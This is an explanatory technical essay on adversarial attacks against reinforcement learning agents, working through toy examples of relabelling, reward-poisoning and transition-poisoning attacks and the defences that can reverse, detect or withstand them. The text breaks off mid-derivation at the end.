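# Why fixed adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning can be undone, and what makes an attack resist defence

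## Learning agents, the ways to attack them, and what a defence can do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go, and developers use the same methods for driving, robot navigation and recommendation systems. An adversarial attack deliberately corrupts an agent's sensor readings, commands, rewards or surroundings. Huang and colleagues first demonstrated such attacks systematically in 2017, according to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for the field, and later researchers found vulnerabilities throughout the learning process.

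Much of this work assumes that the agent trusts its experience. Papers usually call the agent under attack the victim, but "defender" is more useful because an agent that knows it may be under attack (an aware defender) can choose how to respond. If the corruption follows a fixed rule, an aware defender can often work out the rule and undo the corruption. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) raise this objection to earlier attacks in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, and claim to have built random attacks that no defence can counter.

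### A task with two rooms

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Lu and colleagues use an example small enough to solve by hand. Its two states can be thought of as rooms, 0 and 1, and its two actions as buttons, a and b. Button a moves the agent to the other room, and button b leaves it where it is. The reward is 0.06 for staying in room 0, 0.15 for moving from 0 to 1, 0.3 for moving from 1 to 0, and 0.95 for staying in room 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

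A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, each one discounted by how far off it lies:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s.

Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ, here one in ten, that the interaction ends at the next step. The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state recursively, as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. In the two rooms, the best policy is to get to room 1 and stay there. This policy is worth 0.95 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.5 from room 1 and 0.15 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.7 from room 0.

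Regret is the value an agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one for the true environment. An agent that has the buttons the wrong way round presses b in room 0 and a in room 1. Once in room 0, it stays there, which is worth 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. From room 1 it earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.84. Its regret is 8.1 from room 0 and 8.66 from room 1, which is nearly all the value it could have earned.

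### Where an attacker can intervene

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides a time step into four points at which information is exchanged: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation of it, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker can interfere at any of these points.

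A state attack changes the true state, which affects everything later in the step. If the attacker moves the agent back to room 0 at the start of every step, the agent correctly sees that it is in room 0, but no policy can earn more than 0.15 a step, a value of 1.5. An observation attack changes only what the agent sees. An agent in room 1 that sees "room 0" presses a and leaves the room with the high reward. An action attack changes the action that the environment receives, so the agent presses b but the environment receives a. A reward attack changes the reward that the agent records. If staying in room 1 appears to give 0.05 instead of 0.95, a learning agent will conclude that its best policy is to shuttle between the rooms, which has a true value of 2.21 from room 0.

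How much damage an attacker can do with each kind of access depends on the task. McMahan and colleagues put an agent on a ten-by-ten grid with cells of lava, where the best policy earns 3 over 20 steps, and let the attacker interfere only in two unmonitored corners. The optimal attack on observations reduced the total to −100, the optimal attack on actions to −160, and the optimal attack on the true state only to 0. The attack on the true state was the weakest, even though it can move the agent at will, because an agent that lands in lava can see where it is and leaves at once.

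An attacker may also replace the whole transition kernel while the agent learns. In the two rooms, this means rewiring the buttons so that a stays and b moves. The agent learns the rewired environment well, but the resulting policy is the worst possible one in the true environment. Lu and colleagues list several ways to do this. The attacker can change a setting of the training environment, such as the probability that the agent slips when it moves. It can also replace the true kernel with a fake one, or corrupt the observed states consistently enough that the data appear to come from a false kernel.

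Every attacker is limited in some way, and these limits are called attack budgets. McMahan and colleagues restrict each manipulation to a feasible set that may depend on the truth, since a forged camera image, for example, has to resemble the real one. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, cap the size of each change to a reward, while Lu and colleagues cap the expected cost of the whole attack. A small budget protects a reinforcement learning agent less than it protects an image classifier because, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, perturbations compound along a trajectory. One wrong action takes the agent to a state where its next action is wrong too.

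### Before and after training

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by when they occur. Poisoning corrupts training, while evasion modifies the inputs of a trained model. For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues distinguish training-time attacks, which change the policy the agent learns, from test-time attacks, which cause a trained policy to produce bad actions without changing the policy itself.

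Whether the corruption continues after training matters a good deal. Suppose the attacker swaps the two room labels the agent sees, and the agent learns the best policy for what it observes and then stops learning.

| Labels during training | Labels during deployment | True value from room 0 |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 8.7 |
| correct | swapped | 0.6 |
| swapped | correct | 0.6 |
| swapped | swapped | 8.7 |

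If the swap is in place during both training and deployment, the agent learns to press a when it sees "room 1" and b when it sees "room 0". This is the best policy with the observations relabelled, so the agent loses no reward. All the damage in the middle rows comes from the mismatch between training and deployment, so an attacker using a one-to-one relabelling does more damage by starting or stopping the swap when training ends and deployment begins.

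Corrupting rewards after training has no effect on a conventional policy, which no longer uses them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies transformer models that keep learning after deployment. Their parameters stay frozen, but they adapt to a running record of their own states, actions and rewards, so false rewards can still mislead them.

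### Fixed, random and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is a function f that always gives the same corrupted output f(x) for the same true input x, as with the swapped labels above. If no two inputs share an output, the attack is one-to-one and has an inverse. Some fixed attacks are not one-to-one. For example, a sensor might show "room 0" in both rooms, and an agent that acts only on its current observation must then treat the two rooms alike. Fixed attacks can also be easier to carry out. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out that an attacker who makes one static change to the environment does not need the real-time access to the agent that most observation attacks require.

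In a random attack the output also depends on chance, and what a defence can do depends on when the attacker makes the random draw. *Fresh* randomness is a new draw at every step. In a simple case, *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) adds zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every reward of a simulated running robot. The agent can learn little from any single reward, but the error in an average of n independent readings of the same reward shrinks as 0.5/√n, and after 10,000 readings it is about 0.005. *Held* randomness is a single draw that the attacker keeps. Lu and colleagues describe an attacker who picks one permutation uniformly at random from all permutations of the states and applies it to every observation in training. Averaging doesn't help here, because within one run a held random attack looks exactly like a fixed one, and more data only make the agent's estimate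 of the wrong environment more precise. The defender doesn't know the outcome of the draw, even if it knows precisely how the attacker made it.

An adaptive attack responds to the defender. Zhang and colleagues call a reward attack non-adaptive if the change to the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and adaptive if it also depends on the agent's learning progress. They show that, under mild conditions, an adaptive attacker can force a chosen policy on the agent in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while non-adaptive attacks need exponentially many. Sasnauskas and colleagues instead call an attack adaptive if the attacker uses the agent's past interactions. An attacker who retrains against a new defence is also adaptive, but responds more slowly.

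These categories can combine. In one attack that Sasnauskas and colleagues test, the agent faces a bandit, a task with a single state and several "arms" to choose from. The attacker adds a fixed offset to each arm's reward, but only on a random fraction of the steps, so the agent receives a mixture of true and shifted rewards.

### What a defender can do

The most complete defence is to reverse the corruption by recovering x from f(x), then act on x as usual. For this to work, the defender's observations must still contain enough information to determine x, and the defender must know f or be able to learn it.

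To detect an attack, the defender only needs to notice that its observations do not come from the process it expected. It can then stop, discard the data or fall back on another sensor, even if it never finds out what the true values were.

Or the defender can learn to act well despite the corruption. McMahan and colleagues state this as a game: choose the policy π whose value is highest when the attacker answers it with its best response ν, the attack that does best against that particular policy. If the attacker simply wants to do harm, the problem is

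max over π of min over ν of V^{π,ν}.

On the lava grid, the resulting policy passes between the two unmonitored corners and still earns the full reward of 3. It does this without having to detect whether an attack is taking place.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, detection and distillation among the main families of defence. Most of these aim to help the agent act well under attack, and they do not include reversing the attack. McMahan and colleagues complain that nearly all proposed defences are designed for one specific, known attack, which encourages the attacker to design another. NIST says that widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proof of security, and that most mitigations are used because they appear to work.

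### Measuring what an attack leaves behind

Information theory supplies a language for what a corrupted observation still reveals, and a coin is enough to explain it. The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a two-headed coin has 0.

Now someone tosses a fair coin X out of sight and a messenger reports a result Y. The mutual information

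I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

is the drop in uncertainty about the coin once the report is in, where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains. If the messenger inverts one report in ten at random, the listener is 90% sure after each report, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the report has carried 0.53. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are statistically independent.

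The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, the one P that actually produces the data and the one Q that an observer expects:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/Q(y)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average evidence per observation, in bits, that observations drawn from P come from P and not Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) notes that it is not a true distance. It can also be infinite. For example, if Q allows only heads and P also allows tails, a single tail rules out Q. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent.

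The table compares the two measures for a listener who knows the messenger's rule. The listener checks the frequency of heads in the reports against that of a fair coin.

| Messenger's rule | Mutual information per toss | Divergence from fair reports |
|---|---|---|
| always reports the truth | 1 bit | 0 |
| always inverts it | 1 bit | 0 |
| inverts one report in ten, at random | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| inverts or not by a fresh, secret fair coin | 0 | 0 |
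| always reports "heads" | 0 | 1 bit |

A messenger who always inverts the result of a fair coin toss destroys no information, and the reports look normal. A messenger who always reports "heads" destroys all of it and is easy to catch, because ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely from this messenger as from an honest report of a fair coin. Held randomness, where the messenger makes a random choice once and keeps to it, falls between these two cases. If the messenger tosses a secret coin once to decide whether to always tell the truth or always invert, a thousand reports will show the listener which tosses matched one another, but not whether any of them was heads.

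Mutual information therefore affects whether a defender can reverse an attack, and divergence affects whether it can detect one. Whether the defender can act well despite the attack depends on whether one policy earns a tolerable value in every environment that could have produced the data. The question is which property of an attack defeats each defence, and whether a single attack can defeat all three.

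## Reversing fixed relabellings of states, actions and transitions

Renaming is the simplest attack and the easiest to undo. For example, a task might have two states, L and R, and two actions, stay and move. Each step that ends in R gives a reward of 1, each step that ends in L gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy moves out of L and stays in R. From either state, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

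During training, an attacker swaps the two state labels that the agent sees but leaves the rewards alone. The agent earns its rewards on steps that appear to end in L, so it learns to stay at "L" and to move away from "R". If the attack stops when training ends, an agent that starts in L stays there, and one that starts in R moves to L and then stays, so the learned policy earns 0 from both states. A defender that knows about the swap can restore the full 10 without retraining by looking up each state in the learned policy under the other label. The agent then does in L what it learned to do at "R", and in R what it learned to do at "L".

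If the attacker keeps the swap in place after deployment, the agent loses nothing, as in the two rooms. A defender that inverts the labels anyway would earn 0. The defender therefore has to know both what the corruption is and when it stops.

### Why a relabelled task has the same values

Let f be a one-to-one map from the true states onto the labels that the agent sees. The agent then experiences a task with kernel P′ and rewards R′, where

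P′(f(s′) | f(s), a) = P(s′ | s, a) and R′(f(s), a, f(s′)) = R(s, a, s′).

A policy π′ that acts on labels amounts to a policy on the true states, π(a | s) = π′(a | f(s)). The Bellman equation for π′ at the label f(s) is

V′(f(s)) = Σ_a π′(a | f(s)) Σ_s′ P′(f(s′) | f(s), a) [R′(f(s), a, f(s′)) + γV′(f(s′))].

Because f is one-to-one, the sum over s′ includes every label exactly once. Substituting P, R and π for P′, R′ and π′ gives the Bellman equation for π at s. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so V′(f(s)) = V(s). This holds for every policy, so translating the best policy on the labels gives the defender the best policy on the states.

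The same argument covers actions. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, define a relabelling as a one-to-one map f of the states together with a one-to-one map g_s of the actions available in each state s, such that

P′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

with the rewards carried along in the same way. They prove that the optimal policies of the two tasks correspond one to one. To translate an optimal π′ back, the agent in state s takes action a as often as π′ takes g_s(a) at f(s).

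Several of the attacks that Lu and colleagues discuss fit this definition. A permutation of the states turns each action's transition matrix X into P X Pᵀ, where P is here the permutation matrix, so it reorders the rows and columns together. Rewiring the buttons in the two rooms relabels only the actions. A defender that trained under the rewiring and knows how the buttons were rewired presses the other button in each room and loses nothing. In another of their examples, with three states, the second kernel gives "stay" the effect that "left" had under the first, "left" the effect of "right", and "right" the effect of "stay". The best policy under the first kernel is left, right, stay in states 0, 1 and 2. Translating each action gives stay, left, right, which they report as the best policy under the second.

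Both examples rely on rewards that depend only on where a step starts and ends. If pressing button a also carried a penalty, rewiring the buttons would leave that penalty attached to a. The agent would then be learning a different task, and the defender could not simply translate its policy.

Some fixed attacks are one-to-one but are not relabellings in this sense. In Lu and colleagues' grid task, the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 under one transition kernel and 0.2 under the other, and otherwise slips sideways. No renaming of cells or directions turns one kernel into the other. But a defender that knows both kernels, and knows that the attacker always trains the agent under the wrong one, can infer the true kernel from the false one. The defender still has to plan again because it cannot reuse the policy it learned.

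A constant sensor offset relabels a continuous state space by f(s) = s + δ, and the defender reverses it by subtracting δ. Lu and colleagues use such offsets in CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. One of their two settings adds (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) to the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity; the other adds nothing. An agent that trained with the offset and runs without it should add δ to each true reading before consulting its policy. An offset can be reversed this way only if the sensor can represent the shifted values. Adding 30 to every pixel of an image whose maximum value is 255 turns every value from 225 upwards into 255, so the agent cannot recover the original values by subtracting 30.

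### Finding an unknown relabelling

A defender may not know which map the attacker applied, even if that map has an inverse. In the L and R task, staying keeps the agent at the same label and moving takes it to the other one, whether or not the labels have been swapped. The honest and swapped hypotheses therefore predict the same sequences of labels under the same actions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is zero, so observing more transitions does not help the defender tell them apart.

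A relabelling that leaves a task unchanged is an automorphism, or symmetry. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) defines it for the whole task, including rewards. The swap of L and R is not a symmetry by that definition, because only R gives a reward. It is a symmetry of the transitions alone, which is why the defender needs an anchor, meaning some knowledge about the true task that the swap would contradict.

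Rewards can serve as an anchor. If the defender knows that only steps ending in R are rewarded, a single rewarded step that appears to end in L exposes the swap. In the two-room task, the four possible moves all have different rewards, so a defender who knows the reward function can work out from one uncorrupted reward which room it was in and which room it is in now. If the agent in the L and R example still receives rewards after deployment, its first unrewarded step shows that it is using the labels the wrong way round. It then switches and loses only that step's reward, for a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

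Transitions alone can be enough to undo a relabelling of states when the dynamics are asymmetric. One of the transition kernels that Lu and colleagues use has three states. Pressing left in state 0 leaves the agent there. In states 1 and 2, it moves the agent to the next lower state with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. A defender that knows this can identify state 0 as the label it never leaves by pressing left, and state 1 as the label from which left leads to state 0. A defender may suspect that labels 0 and 1 have been swapped when they haven't. Each press of left at label 0 then leaves the agent there, which would happen with probability only 0.2 under a swap, so three such presses in a row are 125 times as likely without a swap as with one. If the labels have been swapped, the defender can tell the first time that pressing left moves the agent away from label 0.

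Lu and colleagues remove this reference point by drawing the true kernel at random from all six relabelled versions, although the rewards in that experiment may still let the defender identify the states.

Assuming that the defender knows the true kernel is awkward, because a defender that knows both the kernel and the rewards completely can compute the best policy without any training, so corrupted experience does it no harm. The anchors that matter in practice are weaker than full knowledge of the kernel.

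In CartPole, for instance, a defender could work out most of the offset with elementary physics. With the offset above, a stationary cart appears to have a velocity of 0.3 while its position never changes, so the readings are inconsistent. The pole starts upright, so a first reading of −0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, shows the offset in the angle. The offset in position is harder to find because the track is frictionless and the same everywhere, so the transitions provide no evidence of it until the cart reaches an end.

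Knowing the general form of the dynamics helps in a similar way. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, consider attackers who alter settings of the training environment, such as the friction of a surface, but not the environment's structure. To defend against these attacks, many agents in environments with different settings train a shared model of the dynamics without pooling their raw data. The model learns to adapt quickly to any environment with the same structure. Before deployment, an agent that trained in a poisoned environment downloads the model, fits it to a few transitions from the real environment, and repairs its policy on trajectories simulated with the fitted model. In a three-dimensional grid world, poisoned policies recovered good performance after only two episodes of interaction.

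This agent measures the true setting directly instead of working out what the attacker did, so the method can work even though the attacker in this case adjusts the poisoning as the agent learns. But the defender must have clean transitions from the deployment environment, and Xu and colleagues assume that the sharing arrangement itself is secure. Clean transitions also don't guarantee an anchor. In the example with states L and R, a clean record of the agent moving from L to R, without the reward, looks the same as a corrupted record of it moving from R to L.

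An anchor often narrows the possible relabellings without leaving only one. In a ring of four rooms, for example, an agent might have one button for moving clockwise and one for moving anticlockwise, and an attacker might have renamed both the rooms and the buttons. Eight relabellings are consistent with the transitions: four rotations, each with or without a reflection. If the defender knows which room gives the reward, two remain, the correct one and its mirror image through that room. If the defender also knows that a neighbouring room gives the reward in a second task with the same relabelling, only the correct one remains. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) applies this principle to robots that learn from demonstrations filmed from another viewpoint or performed by a different body. The learner looks for a correspondence between the two domains that fits every task they share.

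However, the mirror image in the first ring task does no harm. Both remaining relabellings map the true task, including its rewards, exactly onto the observed one, so by Joosten and Küfer's result the defender gets an optimal policy whichever it picks. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021), which matches two domains by comparing distances between state-action pairs, likewise recovers an optimal policy only up to an isometry, a rearrangement that preserves those distances. An ambiguity does harm when the transitions have a symmetry that the rewards lack, as in L and R.

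The search can also take a lot of computation, because there are n! ways to relabel n states, or 3,628,800 for ten states. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran prove that finding the symmetries of an MDP is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Existing graph programs handle the average case well, and Narayanamurthy and Ravindran used one, NAutY, to find symmetries in MDPs. The defender also has only estimates of the observed kernel. In their three-state experiment, Lu and colleagues collect 100 transitions per run, about 11 for each state-action pair if they are evenly spread. An estimate of a probability of 0.8 then has a standard error of about 0.12, so the defender has to look for the most likely match instead of an exact one.

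### Fixed attacks that merge states

Lu and colleagues describe one of their permutations as sending state 0 to label 1 and leaving states 1 and 2 unchanged. As written, this rule is not a permutation, because it gives states 0 and 1 the same label. The error doesn't affect their matrix calculation, which correctly swaps the two states. But an attack that followed the rule literally would have no inverse, even though it would still be fixed.

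Suppose L and R look alike to the agent, which has no memory and starts in either with equal probability. Whether it stays, moves or chooses between the two at random, it remains equally likely to be in L or R. Its average reward is therefore 0.5 per step, for a total of 5.

An agent that remembers its first reward does much better. A reward of 1 means it is now in R, and a reward of 0 means it is in L. From then on it can get a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. It works out the state from the rewards without inverting the attacker's map, and loses an average of 0.5 in reward on the first step. If it could not see the rewards either, no amount of memory would raise its value above 5.

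A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a task in which observations need not determine the state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that any fixed observation attacker turns the agent's task into a POMDP in which the attacker's rule determines the observations. The standard treatment replaces the hidden state with a belief, the probability of each state given the history. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) describes how this makes the problem an MDP again, with beliefs as its states. In L and R, the belief starts at one half and the first reward moves it to 0 or 1.

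How much the agent has to remember depends on which histories call for different behaviour. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation. If two such histories require confident and opposite predictions, an agent whose memory does not distinguish them cannot have low regret. Here, "I stayed and got 1" and "I stayed and got 0" are such a pair, because they lead to opposite predictions about whether staying again will yield 1.

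Without memory, the losses can be much worse than in L and R. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give an example with two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while B earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that can see the state earns 10. An agent that always takes the same action earns at best 1 − 9 = −8, because after one reward of 1 it gets −1 on every later step. Choosing by a fair coin toss earns 0 on average. Alternating between A and B earns at least −1 + 9 = 8, but the agent has to remember its last action. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount,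 although this is because they let the size of the rewards grow without limit.

Merging states can also be harmless. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, study maps that merge states on purpose to make a task smaller. Their condition for such a map, an MDP homomorphism, is that

P′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with f(s″) = f(s′),

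and that the expected rewards match. They prove that an optimal policy for the smaller task translates into an optimal policy for the original. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) reports that the values of all other policies carry over too. In one of Ravindran and Barto's examples, the goal of a grid task is to reach any cell in the top row. Only the row matters, so an attacker who hides the column takes away nothing of use. It may even speed up learning, because an ordinary tabular agent treats equivalent cells as unrelated, as *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and has to learn about each one separately.

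L and R also satisfy this condition. Moving from L and staying in R both end in R and give a reward of 1, while staying in L and moving from R both end in L and give no reward. The task therefore reduces to a single state with a good action and a bad action, and a value of 10. Someone simplifying a model can look up the original state to tell whether the good action means stay or move, but the agent under attack can't, because the attacker has hidden that state.

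Merging states is safe for an agent without memory if each action, identified by name, has equivalent effects in all the merged states. This stricter kind of equivalence is called bisimulation. Joosten and Küfer consider its dependence on action names a weakness because it doesn't treat rotated or reflected Go positions as equivalent, but an agent that must choose actions by name needs this strictness.

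Even bisimulation is a stricter condition than the agent needs. The agent only needs one good action that suits all the states it cannot tell apart. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give a three-state example in which the best policy without an attack is action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. Their attacker shows state 1 as 2, and shows both 2 and 3 as 1, so the original policy earns no reward. But the merged states 2 and 3 call for the same action. If the attacker keeps using the same map, a defender that knows it can take action 2 when it sees "2" and action 1 when it sees "1", and lose no reward.

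When merged states do need different actions, the defender's remaining option is memory, and computing how to use it can be hard. In the 2021 paper on learned adversaries, the agent crosses a grid with traps while a fixed attacker shifts each observation by up to one cell. Under this attack, the policy that was best without it repeatedly runs into a trap. A POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost eliminated the attacker's effect. Such solvers work only on fairly small tasks, so for simulated robots the researchers used neural networks with memory. Memory alone did not protect them. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the reward of a network with memory but no training under attack fell from 5,609 to −886 under the worst attack they tried. Avoiding memory does not make the computation easy either, because finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, a result of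 Littman's that *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites.

For memory to help, the agent also needs time to act on what it learns. If the task ended at the first step with zero reward in L and R, the agent would still learn its state from the first reward, but half the time this would be too late, and its value would be 5 again.

Lu and colleagues' objection to deterministic attacks therefore holds only if the map is one-to-one and the defender can identify it. In L and R, an attacker can violate the first condition without randomness by merging the labels, or the second by swapping them and hiding the rewards.

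## Working back from poisoned rewards to the true ones

A defender can use rewards to work out which labels an attacker has swapped, so an attacker has good reason to corrupt the rewards too. Some fixed changes to the rewards need no defence, because the best policy stays the same. Positive rescaling is the simplest. If an attacker doubles every reward in the two-room task, the value of every policy doubles. If it then adds 5 to each reward, every value rises by a further 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. Neither change affects the ranking of the policies.

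Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a much larger harmless family, potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(s) remains, where s is the starting state. Every policy's value from s therefore changes by the same amount.

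Suppose Φ is 0 in room 0 and 10 in room 1. Entering room 1 now appears to earn 9.15 instead of 0.15, leaving it appears to earn −9.7, and staying there appears to earn −0.05 a step. Staying is still best, because it is worth −0.05 / 0.1 = −0.5 (the true 9.5 minus 10), while leaving is worth −9.7 + 0.9 × 8.7 = −1.87.

Developers use shaping to guide an agent towards a goal, but a bonus that isn't potential-based can backfire. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 on every step and earns 100 at its goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Each round trip then earns 1, so the bicycle earns more by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal. Under potential-based shaping, the step back would take away the bonus of 3, and the round trip would lose 2, as it did without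 the bonus.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the task, any other change may make a worse policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result. For a single known task, though, many more changes are harmless. In the two rooms, for example, an attacker could cut the reward for staying in room 0 from 0.06 to −5 without affecting the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

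### The smallest change that installs a chosen policy

An attacker who wants to do harm has to leave this set, but may want to go no further than necessary. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker with a target policy π† who looks for the reward function R̂ closest to the true one, R, that makes the target best by a margin ε:

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π.

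Here ρ(π) is the policy's score, its average reward per step, and ρ̂(π) is its score under the poisoned rewards. For discounted tasks, the score is (1 − γ) times the value, so with γ = 0.9, a value of 9.5 becomes a score of 0.95.

The number of competing policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to check the target policy's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. With two actions and a hundred states, that leaves 100 constraints instead of about 10³⁰. The attacker's problem is then convex, and it has a solution as long as every policy keeps visiting every state.

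*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) gives a small example with one state and seven actions. Action 1 earns 10, action 7 earns 9 and action 4 earns 3. The other four earn less than actions 1 and 7 and don't affect the result. The attacker wants the agent to choose action 4, and so needs its reward to be at least 1 higher than any other. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers action 1 from 10 to 7, raises action 4 from 3 to 8 and lowers action 7 from 9 to 7. These changes of −3, +5 and −2 give a distance of √38, or about 6.2.

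An attacker who poisons an agent while it learns has to alter the reward every time the agent takes an action whose reward is false. In this example the agent settles on action 4, which has a false reward, so the attacker must keep altering it indefinitely. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore also consider an attacker who leaves the rewards of the target actions alone and lowers the others just far enough for the agent to prefer the target. Action 4 still earns 3, and every other action that earns more than 2 drops to 2. Once the agent has settled on action 4, the attacker no longer has to alter any rewards. In simulations with a standard learning algorithm, the average amount of alteration under this attack fell towards zero, while the total under the unrestricted attack grew in proportion to time.

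### Poisoning the transitions

The attacker can instead keep the rewards unchanged and look for the transition kernel closest to the original that makes the target policy best. This is harder because changing the transitions also changes how often each policy visits each state, so the problem is no longer convex. It may also have no solution. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, no kernel makes one policy better than another.

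The transition attack that Rakhsha and colleagues construct uses the state with the lowest value under the target policy as a sink. It makes actions that compete with the target more likely to lead there and leaves the transitions of the target's own actions unchanged. The attack works if the target policy's prospects are far enough above those in the sink. On a four-state chain, the reward attack succeeded at every margin from 0 to 1, but the transition attack was infeasible above 0.85. On a hundred-state version, the reward attack took 0.8 seconds to compute and the transition attack took 157 seconds. A follow-up by the same five researchers, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), gives further bounds on how much an attacker must change rewards and transitions.

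### Finding every reward function that fits

In an earlier version of their paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) proposed a defence against minimal-cost reward poisoning. The defender knows the true transitions and the attacker's rule, but sees only the poisoned rewards.

The defence starts by computing the best policy under the poisoned rewards, which is the attacker's target. In the seven-action task, the defender sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7 and learns that the attacker wants action 4.

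Next it looks for competitors tied at exactly ε behind the target action. An attacker who changes as little as possible lowers a competitor only until the margin is met, so every competitor it lowered ends up exactly ε behind. Actions 1 and 7 are both exactly 1 behind action 4. An action further behind already met the margin, so the attacker had no reason to lower it.

The ties determine which true rewards are possible. Let ψ^π(s, a) be the discounted share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, so that a policy's score is the sum of ψ^π(s, a) R(s, a) over all pairs. Let π†{s;a} be the neighbour that takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target. Lemma 1 of the paper shows that a reward function R could have produced R̂ if and only if

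R = R̂ + Σ α_{s,a} (ψ^{π†{s;a}} − ψ^{π†}), summed over the ties, with every α_{s,a} ≥ 0.

With a single state, the true rewards of actions 1, 4 and 7 must therefore be 7 + α₁, 8 − α₁ − α₇ and 7 + α₇. The actual rewards of 10, 3 and 9 correspond to α₁ = 3 and α₇ = 2, but the defender cannot find these values because other rewards would have led to the same poisoned ones. Examples are 15, 0 and 7, and also 7, 8 and 7, which the attacker would not have needed to change.

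The defender can recover only part of the true rewards because the attack is a projection. The reward functions under which the target wins by ε form a region with flat sides, and the attacker moves the true rewards to the nearest point in it. Points outside the region that lie on the same line perpendicular to a side all move to the same point on that side. Where several sides meet at a corner, a wedge of points moves to the corner. Even a defender who knows the attack's fixed rule exactly can't invert it, because different true rewards can produce the same poisoned rewards. The defender can still recover whatever the projection leaves unchanged, which here is the sum of the three rewards, 22 before and after the attack.

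### Choosing a policy without knowing the true rewards

The defender now looks for the policy with the highest score in the worst plausible case. Suppose it chooses actions 1, 4 and 7 with probabilities p₁, p₄ and p₇. Its true expected reward is

7p₁ + 8p₄ + 7p₇ + α₁(p₁ − p₄) + α₇(p₇ − p₄).

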